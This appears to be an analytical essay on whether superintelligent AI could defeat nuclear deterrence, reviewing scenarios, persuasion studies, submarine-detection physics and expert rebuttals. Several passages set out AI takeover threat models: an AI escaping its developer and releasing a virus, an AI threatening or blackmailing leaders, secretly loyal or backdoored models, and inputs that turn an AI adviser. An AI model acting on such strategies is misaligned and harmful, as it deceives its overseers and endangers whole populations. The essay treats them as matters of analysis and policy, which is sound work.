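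The story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also has no clear moment of attack. An AI escapes from the company that trained it, hides, and releases an engineered virus that causes cancer, so that people come to depend on AI for treatment. The AI doesn't need to defeat any nuclear arsenal, because nobody knows there is an enemy. One country's lead over another hardly matters here. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as an illustration of how a takeover could happen, not as a forecast.

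### What a detailed story can establish

Lawfare describes "scenario scrutiny", Kokotajlo's name for testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work in practice. The method is good at exposing missing steps. It can also refute a claim that something is impossible by showing a coherent sequence of events in which it happens. *AI 2027* makes a reasonable case that a nuclear arsenal doesn't guarantee the survival of a government that has lost control of its own AI systems. It doesn't show that a country with superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's weapons, because nobody in the story tries to do this.

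A coherent scenario can also be improbable. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, says the team had to include details it knew were unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the story's AIs develop. Suppose the slowdown ending's account of China's fate requires that China doesn't go to war, that its leaders trust a disloyal AI, that the two AIs reach a secret deal, and that no missile crew intervenes. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 24% chance. At 90% each, it has a 66% chance. Other sequences could lead to the same result, so the outcome could be likely even if this sequence isn't.

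The outcome also depends on how fast AI improves. In the race ending, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At one-fifth the speed, that step would take almost four years, giving China time to disperse its missiles, build decoys and add warheads.

The AI Futures Project tried to make governments behave realistically in *AI 2027*, and says that more than a dozen tabletop exercises, with hundreds of participants, informed the scenario. Players in such exercises can find moves that a single writer would miss, but they risk nothing, so their willingness to gamble on nuclear war is weak evidence of how real presidents would act.

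The team's record on AI is better. Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026, and Inference Magazine's review of the scenario considers the team well qualified to forecast AI capabilities, though it adds that the scenario can also be read as speculative fiction. As with Aschenbrenner's computing forecasts, this record is little evidence that the team is right about submarine warfare or the loyalty of Chinese officers. The nuclear passages are all set in August 2027 or later, so they cannot be checked against events yet.

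Kokotajlo and colleagues compare forecasting the strategy of a very capable AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A spectator can expect the better player to win without predicting the moves, but only because chess has fixed rules and a long record of results. There is no record of contests between superintelligences and nuclear arsenals. Pimpale's article in AI Frontiers is more useful on the disarming strike than any of these stories because it gives costs and technical reasons that a critic can check. He expects AI to make the necessary hardware much cheaper by the mid-2030s, several years later than the new weapons appear in *AI 2027*.

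## 2019 to 2026: persuading, subverting or capturing the people who control the weapons

A country's nuclear weapons can be well hidden and in working order but still fail to protect it if nobody gives or carries out the order to use them. Writers on AI have described four ways a superintelligence could bring this about. It could persuade leaders not to retaliate, recruit or mislead the people who operate the forces, install a compliant government, or gain ground in steps that are each too small to justify a nuclear response. An attacker could use these methods without locating the country's submarines. It could also try most of them in peacetime and try again if they failed, which is impossible with a disarming strike.

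Most of the texts are about an AI acting for itself or a small group seizing power in its own country, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to two rival states.

### Kokotajlo and the conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be worth as much as those 30 years. He thought that in such a future there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He later found a mistake in the argument. When everyone innovates ten times faster, the same stock of secret ideas gives a lead only a tenth as long. He also explained that he pictured a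 company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skullduggery, rather than fighting a war against the United States.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), also by Kokotajlo, gives historical examples of political conquest. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Each took an emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. Both also recruited local allies, and by the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo put more weight on diplomacy than Aschenbrenner did in citing the same conquest. He suggested that an AI takeover might look like a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the AI advisers would turn out to be in charge.

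The hostage emperors are the most relevant part of the comparison, because so few people have authority over nuclear weapons. But the Aztecs rebelled within a year, and Cortés had to win a war after his hostage died. Controlling the emperor had only delayed resistance, though a nuclear attacker might need a delay of only a few hours.

### Talking a leader out of retaliating

In his 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman described persuasion as part of a larger bargain. He imagined an AI that no longer obeyed anyone and could credibly threaten mass destruction. It would promise to spare those who cooperated, and it could offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind. It might also use hacking to locate individual leaders and threaten their lives. It would negotiate better than any human politician and know many of the other side's secrets. Shulman was more cautious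 when Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a superhuman chatbot's propaganda might destroy a country's morale. He said there is "a lot of resistance to persuasion" and treated it as one tool among several that might tip the balance.

Threats and bribes can work on a leader whose opinions never change, because they alter what the leader stands to gain or lose. The leader also learns who the enemy is. A government that received a threat could move its leaders, put its forces on alert or give more people the authority to launch.

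An attacker that relied on argument could fairly point out that retaliation can't undo an attack and may lead to the destruction of any cities still standing. Some people in the chain of command have reached this conclusion on their own. Denis Healey, who would have decided whether to retaliate in the 1960s if an attack had killed the British prime minister, later said he would not have done so. A superintelligence might therefore only need to strengthen doubts a leader already had.

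But the attacker would have to know about that doubt beforehand. Healey revealed his decades later, and the Soviet Union could hardly have attacked on a guess about one minister's conscience. Even if an AI could predict with 90% confidence that a leader would give in, an attacker relying on it would be accepting a one-in-ten chance of losing its own cities.

### What the experiments measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. The researchers assigned 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to change the person's mind. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified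 model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of an earlier GPT-4o version's effect remained.

Three of their results bear on what a superintelligence might do:

- **Size helped only a little.** A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, even a millionfold increase would add less than ten points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.
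- **Knowing the person helped even less.** Giving a model someone's views and personal details added about 0.4 points.
- **Facts worked best, whether or not they were true.** Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

These results count against the idea that scale alone will soon produce an AI that can talk anyone into anything. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might find approaches that no one has tested. The personal details used were also facts such as age and political party, whereas Shulman imagined an AI with stolen secrets, which are more useful for blackmail than for argument.

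Two papers from 2026 go further. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders and finds that the AI does better. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on what people do as well as what they think, using tests such as whether they donated a bonus or worked at a clicking task to raise money. Donating a small bonus, however, is a much smaller step than giving up a country's defence.

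The best evidence on everyday use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it. For some participants, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or slanted in favour of social media.

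| What the chatbot did | Average shift in opinion, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Argued quietly about basic income for eight weeks, when the subject came up | 0.034 |
| Gave a slanted account of social media to people paid to discuss it | 0.168 |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 |

The researchers estimate that eight weeks of quiet persuasion would have moved a vote on basic income by about one percentage point, and one open conversation by 21. One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up in the quiet group. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of that group never saw basic income mentioned. But if the quiet arguments had no effect on those people, the effect on the others was still only about 0.057 standard deviations, roughly a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

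If an AI system advised a president during a nuclear crisis, the crisis would already be under discussion. The social media test is the closest of the three to that situation, because people asked about the topic and got a slanted answer from an assistant they had been using for weeks. An adversary who corrupted the president's system might therefore have more influence than the eight-week result suggests.

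### From a survey answer to a nuclear decision

Participants in these experiments lost nothing by moving a slider, and the chatbot did not belong to a country that was attacking their own. A leader would know or suspect that the enemy wanted to prevent retaliation, and would also have advisers and standing plans, and perhaps years of public promises to keep.

The experiments also measure average effects, while deterrence may depend on a single person. A technique that changed the minds of one voter in five could decide an election, but a nuclear attacker who relied on it would still run a high risk of retaliation. If a leader were 95% likely to retaliate and persuasion reduced this by 21 percentage points, the largest shift in the American study, the attacker would still face a 74% chance of retaliation.

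Time pressure in a crisis could help either side. Leaders may have only minutes to check a false claim, but they might also refuse to listen to anything new and follow the plan they had rehearsed. Slow persuasion in peacetime seems more promising for the attacker, since some of the effect in the British experiments lasted at least a month. Over several years, an AI might convince a government that its rival was harmless, or that it should keep fewer submarines at sea. That would weaken the deterrent without the AI having to change a leader's decision during an attack.

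### Reaching the people who operate the weapons

If the leader does order retaliation, the crews still have to carry it out. Shulman thought a hostile AI could steal money, contact people electronically and hire them under false pretences. Human spies have long recruited insiders. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold secrets to the Soviet Union for about 17 years before his arrest in 1985. The Soviets learned a great deal from him, but knowing about a force doesn't by itself enable an enemy to stop it from firing.

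Nuclear forces usually require at least two people to agree to a launch so that one officer cannot start a war, but this means one recruited officer might prevent a launch. The attacker would still need a recruit on every crew that could respond. If the attacker had a 50% chance of success with each of five submarines, and the chances were independent, the chance of stopping all five from launching would be about 3%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. Each recruitment attempt also risks exposing the whole operation, because a loyal officer may report it.

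The chances would not be independent if all the crews relied on the same AI. In a short scenario in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), most of a country's military uses one AI system for strategic advice. A group of officers hacks it, and it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. An enemy state could do something similar to nuclear crews, and would then need one successful deception instead of dozens of recruits. For example, it could make the crews' AI tell them that a launch order was fake.

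Forethought also warns of "secret loyalties", where an AI system appears to serve one institution but actually serves someone else. Researchers have already trained simple AI models to hide their aims until a particular signal appears. Forethought thinks a foreign adversary could insert a secret loyalty, although it considers the leaders of AI companies a greater danger. Its remedies include buying military AI from several independent suppliers and auditing it for hidden aims. Nuclear crews can protect themselves more simply by not taking advice from AI about whether an order is genuine.

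### A government that does what the attacker wants

A coup could put the whole arsenal under a friendlier government. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions. Coups often succeed because everyone comes to believe that resistance is pointless, and an AI that controlled military communications could create that belief. If robots had replaced many of the soldiers, the plotters would need even fewer supporters.

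Nuclear weapons have not protected governments from their own armed forces. General Pervez Musharraf took power in Pakistan in 1999, a year after its nuclear tests. In August 1991, Soviet plotters held President Gorbachev at his holiday villa and cut his communications, including the link for his nuclear briefcase. Their coup collapsed within three days. Nobody fired a nuclear weapon in either case, probably because there was no foreign enemy to target.

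A foreign power would find it harder to neutralize an arsenal by arranging a coup. Musharraf's government kept its nuclear weapons and continued to deter India with them. The foreign power would need new rulers who stayed obedient after they gained control of the arsenal, and officers who accepted those rulers. If the officers discovered who was behind the coup, they might treat it as an attack.

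Forethought focuses mainly on coups in the country that leads in AI. It suggests that whoever seized power might then control the rest of the world, because rapid AI progress could make that country dominant. But the coup would not help them against foreign nuclear arsenals, such as Russia's submarines, which they would face like any other government.

A rival government could also become compliant if it came to depend on foreign AI. Shulman thought countries that had fallen behind might trade a great deal for access to the most advanced systems. In his story, the seller is an AI that has escaped control and wants land, workers and factories in return. A leading state could make a similar offer. If the buyer ran its power grid, factories and army on the seller's AI, it could suffer severe losses for refusing a demand. The AI might also be secretly loyal to the seller.

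Dependence on other countries has so far done little to make nuclear-armed states obey them. North Korea relies on China but has ignored its objections to nuclear tests, and it carried out five more tests after the UN imposed sanctions over the first in 2006. Western sanctions over Crimea in 2014 did not prevent Russia's full invasion of Ukraine eight years later. Outside information has not loosened the North Korean government's control either, despite decades of South Korean loudspeaker broadcasts and leaflets. South Africa did give up its nuclear weapons around 1990, but its government was responding to a safer neighbourhood and a coming change of regime as well as to foreign pressure. A superintelligence might run such campaigns far more skilfully, but governments that fear for their survival have been willing to endure great hardship.

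### Steps below the nuclear threshold

The online essay that argues nuclear arsenals only buy time applies the strategy of salami slicing, or gaining ground a little at a time, to superintelligence. For example, if the United States wanted to secure Taiwan's independence, it could build overwhelming conventional forces while a propaganda campaign convinced the Chinese elite that a war over the island would end in humiliation. Meanwhile, deniable automated attacks could slow China's industry and military research. Each success would enlarge the American lead and make the next demand easier.

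This version requires less of the technology than the others because no single step destroys a city, so nobody has to talk a leader out of retaliating for such an attack. Nuclear powers have also tolerated more than their warnings suggested. Neither Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 nor Ukraine's capture of about 1,000 square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region in 2024 led to nuclear use.

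Nobody knows which step would lead a leader to order a nuclear attack. According to the essay, that decision can depend on domestic politics, the leader's pride, or a belief that the regime is about to fall. A leader might tolerate great losses for years and then overreact to a minor insult. The attacker's AI would have to predict or manipulate that reaction with almost no examples to learn from, since no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945.

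Small risks also add up. If each step has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war, 20 steps carry a 33% chance. At 0.5% per step, the combined chance is about 10%. The risk would probably rise towards the end, when the demands threatened the rival's government. Salami slicing is therefore a more believable way to take a rival's allies, trade and influence than to remove its government or its weapons. It could still produce a usable advantage, because a state that got its way on Taiwan and a dozen similar disputes might not care that its rival still had missiles.

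### Advisers on both sides

The same essay predicts that AI persuasion will be very effective against a person without help, but tentatively concludes that leaders' own AI systems would protect them. Leaders would trust those systems more than an enemy's, and the systems would usually be arguing for the truth, which is easier. The British experiments give this conclusion some support, because the most persuasive methods also produced more false claims, which an adviser could catch.

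The protection is weaker when the attacker's AI is far more capable, since the defender's system might not recognize the deception. It would also help less if the attacker made a true argument, such as that retaliation would lead to the destruction of the remaining cities. The attacker could also target the adviser. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes inputs that could make an AI system switch sides or adopt a new belief. Kokotajlo thought such tricks would work better on AI than on people, because an attacker could steal a copy and experiment on it until something worked. He expected AI persuasion and the defences against it to improve gradually, and public reasoning to get somewhat worse, but he did not expect AI persuasion to drive the world mad.

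A government with weak AI has other ways to resist. It can require nuclear decisions to involve several people who meet in person, use advisers that have no connection to outside networks, and settle in advance what its forces will do after an attack. Instructions already in a submarine's safe, for example, remain there after the prime minister who wrote them is dead and can no longer be persuaded to change them. But fixed instructions, like automatic retaliation, can raise the risk of an accidental war.

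## 2025 and 2026: nuclear specialists answer the claim mechanism by mechanism

In August 2025 Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani published *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* in *Foreign Affairs*. They examined the ways AI might defeat a nuclear arsenal and found serious obstacles to each. They made the technical case at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded that November and released in March 2026 as *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*.

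Much of the specialists' detail comes from a 2025 special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Glaser (2025) introduced the issue in *The End of MAD?* and concluded that American prospects for limiting the damage from a major rival's retaliation are "poor and declining". The contributors studied small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technologies rather than superintelligence, so only some of their findings apply to it.

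### Why submarines are hard to find

Because seawater blocks radar, sound is the main way to detect a submerged submarine. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Navies are also making their submarines quieter, and shipping adds to the background noise. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

Winter-Levy thinks AI would help find submarines mainly by combining many weak clues. Software could merge sonar recordings with magnetic readings (a steel hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field), radar images of faint wakes, reports from underwater drones, intercepted signals and information from spies. Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) why this is less powerful than it sounds.

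The software behind a sonar array has to sort sounds into submarines and noise thousands or millions of times an hour. If it makes a million judgements an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 10,000, its operators get 100 false reports an hour and perhaps one real one. They can make the software less sensitive to reduce the false reports, but it will then miss the quietest submarines. When false reports are dense enough, a tracking program joins them into the paths of submarines that don't exist. Stefanick notes that the program can then lose the real submarines even with unlimited computing power. A superintelligence using the same sensors would face this limit too, though it might design better sensors.

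Stefanick also calculated how long a hunt would take. In his example, five Russian or Chinese missile submarines patrol separate areas of 600,000 square kilometres each. The United States knows the areas and sends two attack submarines into each. They detect anything within 10 kilometres and move at 10 kilometres an hour. If the missile submarines stayed still, covering every area would take 63 days. Because they move, they can slip into water that the hunters have already checked, and the chance of finding any one of them within *t* days is roughly

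P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/63)

After 60 days, the attacker has about a 10% chance of having found all five submarines. After about 180 days, the chance is 95% for each submarine but only 77% for all five. The example favors the attacker because it leaves out decoys and attacks on the searching forces.

Mass production could change the result. The attacker would need about 2,900 vehicles as capable as the original ten to have a 99% chance of finding each submarine within a day. That number is close to the few thousand underwater drones in *AI 2027*, and the robot economy Shulman described could build them.

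Small drones, however, are much less capable than attack submarines. They would have to follow a nuclear submarine in relay, so they would need to communicate. Stefanick assumes a communication range of 10 kilometres, which he considers high. Following American submarines across 10 million square kilometres would then take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. He calls this impractical. Cheap robots would make it more affordable, but the drones' signals would still reveal them.

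Russia and China keep their missile submarines in waters near home, where they can deploy sensors, mines and patrol aircraft. They can use these defenses to hunt any vessel that comes looking for the submarines. If that vessel is three times as likely in any hour to pass a defender's sensor as to find a missile submarine, the defender has a 75% chance of detecting it first. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a pursuer past a sensor.

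Stefanick had already examined the two space-based methods that Pimpale proposed. Lasers cannot penetrate cloud, which covers 50% to 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, and any object about 10 metres across could look like a submarine. Radar can sometimes detect a wake, but the wake fades when a submarine moves slowly at depth, as missile submarines usually do. He found no evidence that an orbiting radar could reliably detect such submarines.

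Stefanick concluded that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces "over the next 20 years and beyond". Sanchez (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*. Sanchez examined technologies including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. This is strong evidence that known sensors are not about to make the oceans transparent, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence that does its own research in ocean physics, since Stefanick considered neural networks of the kind available in early 2024.

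Submarines are most exposed at their ports, where satellites can see them at the pier and an attacker can follow them out to sea without having to search. The United States did this to Soviet submarines so reliably that Admiral David Jeremiah later said it "could do a body count" of them. This would be harder today because the United States has about 50 attack submarines, down from 96 in 1985, and its rivals' submarines are quieter. But waiting outside a few known harbours would take far fewer drones than searching an ocean. Stefanick answers that defenders can concentrate their own sensors there too.

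### Ten submarines and one shared mistake

An attacker with a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines would find all ten only about 60% of the time if the chances were independent. They might not be, because one mistaken assumption about how sound travels, or one new decoy that the rival saved for a war, could hide every submarine at once. In the table, the chance of finding any given submarine is always 95%, and only the cause of failure changes.

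| Cause of failure | Chance of finding all ten | Chance of missing one or two | Chance of missing three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bad luck with each submarine | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| A 3% chance that one flaw hides all ten, plus separate bad luck | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Only a flaw that hides all ten | 95% | 0% | 5% |

Shared causes make both complete success and the worst outcome more likely. The 60% figure may therefore understate the attacker's chance of complete success. But in the last row, the attacker has a one-in-twenty chance of starting a nuclear war against a rival whose whole submarine fleet is intact.

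Correlated failures also make the 95% figure harder to trust. If failures were independent, tracking ten submarines in peacetime would test the system ten times. If one hidden countermeasure could defeat the system everywhere, the ten successes would be closer to a single test, and the rival might not have used the countermeasure yet. An attacker could reduce this danger by using several unrelated detection methods, but relying on one AI system to interpret all the data would increase it.

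### Mobile launchers

Missile trucks are easier to find with AI. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can photograph them and estimate their weight and speed. A model trained on such material could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search.

In most public models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be, so cutting that area by nine-tenths would cut the number of warheads needed by about nine-tenths.

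By the same arithmetic, a defender with faster or better-hidden trucks could force an attacker to use many more warheads. RAND's model required three warheads for a truck that had ten minutes to drive away. The area a truck could be in grows with the square of the distance it can drive, so a truck twice as fast would require about 12. If netting instead hid a truck's movements for the 20 minutes before launch, the truck would have 30 minutes to move, and the attacker would need about 27 warheads. Against 100 such trucks, the total would rise from 300 warheads to 2,700, more than the United States has deployed. The real increase would be smaller because trucks keep mostly to roads.

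Thomas MacDonald, who had criticized Lieber and Press in 2018 for neglecting improvements in hiding, studied radar satellites that could follow moving trucks through cloud and darkness. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, he found that tracking the trucks would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures, some already available, could defeat the system. Drawing on MacDonald's more recent work, Lalwani mentions netting and decoys, and adds that in a crisis a country could attack satellites and move its trucks unseen. She calls this provocative and therefore unlikely in peacetime.

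MacDonald's cost objection may not last. If AI made military hardware ten times cheaper, as Pimpale suggests, the United States could easily afford the satellites. The netting is likely to remain an obstacle for longer. If it keeps a radar pulse from reaching the truck, even a superintelligence would need another source of information, such as ground sensors or spies.

Some specialists are less confident about China. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that China's arsenal will be more vulnerable in the near term than its warhead count suggests, citing Israel's attacks on Iranian missile forces and Ukraine's on Russian bombers. Those attacks show how much spies and drones can add to satellite data. But in a nuclear first strike, destroying only about half of a rival's launchers, as Israel said it had done in Iran, would be disastrous for the attacker.

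### Missile defence

Above the atmosphere, a light decoy balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air resistance. Machine learning could compare readings from several sensors and pick out small differences in heat or radar reflection. But it would need reliable data on the rival's decoys, which the rival has reason to hide. Winter-Levy adds that a country that knew its missile tests were being watched could stage misleading ones. A superintelligence could simulate thousands of possible decoys but still might not know which one the rival was saving for a war.

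Decoys are only one way to get past missile defences. The United States began studying the problem in the early 1950s, and CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* lists American projects for warheads that were hard to see on radar, manoeuvring warheads, a Minuteman II with seven warheads instead of one, and weapons to attack the defending radars.

Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a single intercontinental missile but would do much worse against a barrage. Submarines can also launch missiles from unexpected directions, so the defender can't concentrate its interceptors along one route.

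On the longer contest, Winter-Levy cites Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Her article for the special issue considers whether new technology allows missile defence to catch up. It was on the programme of the Center for Nuclear Security Policy's *The End of MAD?* conference in 2025. Winter-Levy thinks AI will help with prediction and perhaps with lighter interceptors, but that a national system takes years to build and rivals will spend those years preparing to defeat it.

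He also told 80,000 Hours that the United States was talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That figure is close to the top of the range that Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published in September 2025, which was about $250 billion to $3.6 trillion depending on what the system had to stop. It was not an official budget, and President Trump had put the cost at $175 billion. The $3.5 trillion figure is a reasonable guide to what a very ambitious shield might cost at today's prices, but it is little help in estimating the cost once robots build the interceptors. Lower costs also wouldn't solve the problem of decoys that the sensors can't recognize.

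### Command and control

Lalwani accepts that many parts of the American command system are already vulnerable to attack. Governments protect these systems mainly by having several ways to carry out each task. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so an attacker would gain little by using AI to find them. AI might make it easier to track command posts on trucks and aircraft, or to attack the satellites that give warning of a launch.

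Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. Weaknesses that would let one country into another's nuclear networks may already exist. But these networks are probably among the best protected anywhere, they run on different software and frequencies, and some equipment isn't digital. The attacker would also have to stay inside undetected for a long time. If the defender discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a first strike was coming.

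The attacker can't rehearse on the real network for the same reason. It would have to build a copy, which would be only as accurate as its knowledge of a secret system. The United States and Israel reportedly tested Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, on similar machines. But they did not risk nuclear retaliation if Stuxnet failed, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would probably find more flaws in a copy than human hackers would, but it could not be sure that the copy matched the original.

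Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters of last resort, one for each missile submarine. The letter may order retaliation, forbid it, leave the decision to the commander, or tell the crew to join an ally. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. A commander who can't contact London reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. An attacker might fake the broadcasts, but it would need to know every other check the crew makes, and it could not safely assume that the letter forbids retaliation.

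The Soviet Perimeter system was less automatic than its nickname, Dead Hand, suggests. By most accounts, leaders would activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. The orders could therefore get through even if cables and ground stations had been destroyed. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

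### Windows of vulnerability

Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't claim that these obstacles will protect every country at every moment. If a breakthrough comes faster than a rival can respond to it, the rival goes through a window of vulnerability, a period in which an attack might succeed. A simple way to estimate its length is

window = time for the rival to notice + time for it to adapt − time for the attacker to prepare

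Suppose the leader needs five years to build a missile shield, and its rival notices after one year and takes three more to adapt. The rival finishes a year early, so no window of vulnerability opens. Now suppose the breakthrough is software that finds missile trucks in data the leader already collects. The rival might take 18 months to notice and three more months to disperse its forces. If the leader needs a year to test the software and plan an attack, the window lasts nine months. These numbers are invented, but they show why Winter-Levy thinks better data analysis could open larger windows than visible construction would. They also show how much the rival gains by dispersing its forces before it has proof of danger.

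American tracking of Soviet submarines depended partly on such a window. Winter-Levy says that between the 1960s and the 1980s the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter or change how it used them, and that many of them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The advantage lasted for years but never made a splendid first strike possible, because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

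Writers on AI complain that the specialists assume ordinary rates of progress. Luisa Rodriguez made this point during the interview, noting that the case for submarines assumed rivals would have time to respond. The complaint fits Stefanick's argument. He expects sensors to improve in parallel in the United States, Russia and China, and defenders to benefit first because they are closer to home. Sensors would not improve in parallel if one country had superintelligence and its rival did not. In AI Frontiers, Pimpale argues that this kind of gap could end mutual assured destruction.

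Winter-Levy and Lalwani considered very fast progress. Winter-Levy said the laws of physics would still apply, although he was not sure he would go as far as Geist, who called some of the problems computationally intractable. He also expected armed forces to take much longer to test a new capability and rewrite their plans than to acquire it, and leaders to hesitate before relying on it. But slow institutions would delay the defender too. Paul Bracken's 2020 study for FPRI observed that there are too many new military technologies for anyone to manage them all from the top. A superintelligence might remove that human limit for the side that had one.

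The specialists' arguments about cost, software patches and better defensive sensors assume that the rival keeps up, so they are weaker against a large lead in AI. Their arguments about noise, blocked radar signals and the impossibility of rehearsing an attack apply even if the rival falls behind, and it could still send its submarines and missile trucks out of their bases. Even a long lead might not be enough if the rival did this early, but if it waited for proof, a lead of a year or two could plausibly make its land-based forces very vulnerable. Its submarines at sea would be much harder to reach.

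Adapting also creates dangers. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and submarines that communicate less are harder to control. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), an account of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, warns that states fearing AI attacks on their command systems may require fewer steps to launch a counterattack. The expectation of technological progress could by itself have this effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that countries' beliefs about progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks they will take in using AI in nuclear systems.

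Lalwani recommends precautions that make sense however fast AI improves. She says governments should search their nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, include AI experts in nuclear policy, and keep communication channels with rivals open in a crisis. She also wants officials to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon, because a rival that believes them may prepare for a first strike even if none is planned.

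## 2026: AI companies and independent analysts restate the claim

Winter-Levy and Lalwani recorded their interview with 80,000 Hours in November 2025. Over the next seven months, the head of Anthropic, four authors at OpenAI and an independent analyst published three new versions of the claim that the pair had criticized. All three are worded more carefully than Aschenbrenner's essay. The two from AI companies also discuss AI as a possible threat to American deterrents, whereas Aschenbrenner wrote mostly about defeating other countries' weapons.

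### Amodei's doubts about relying on the deterrent

Much of Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns that an authoritarian government, above all China's, could use powerful AI to dominate other countries, for example with a vast army of autonomous drones. One objection is that those countries could threaten a nuclear response. Amodei addresses this objection in one paragraph and two footnotes.

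Amodei defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thought it might be only one or two years away but could take considerably longer. He wrote that he was "not totally sure we can be confident in the nuclear deterrent" against such AI. The AI might find and strike submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or launch a cyberattack on the satellites that detect missile launches. A government might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so gradually that a nuclear response never seemed appropriate.

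He doesn't explain how any of this would work. The attack on satellites would matter most for missiles in silos, which may have to launch before the incoming warheads land, while submarines at sea can wait. The nuclear powers also have ground radars that would detect the warheads later in their flight. A government whose satellites suddenly failed would probably put its forces on alert, so an attack that left the satellites apparently working would be more dangerous.

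Amodei hedges more than anyone else who has made the claim. He acknowledges that these methods might not be feasible and that the deterrent might still work, but thinks the stakes are too high to take the risk. Near the start of the essay, he says that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He therefore argues for caution without estimating how likely deterrence is to fail. Winter-Levy agrees about the stakes. He told 80,000 Hours that if AI did undermine deterrence, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to coerce others. He and Amodei differ mainly over how likely AI is to undermine deterrence and how much governments should do about a small chance of it.

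China could make the same argument from caution, however. Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and would like the United States and its allies to achieve "predominance in powerful AI". A Chinese official who reasoned as he does would conclude that China can't risk relying on its nuclear weapons against American AI, and would want to act before the American lead grew. In a footnote, Amodei warns that countries may disagree about whether deterrence still works and that the disagreement could itself be destabilizing. He also has a commercial interest in the policy, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies.

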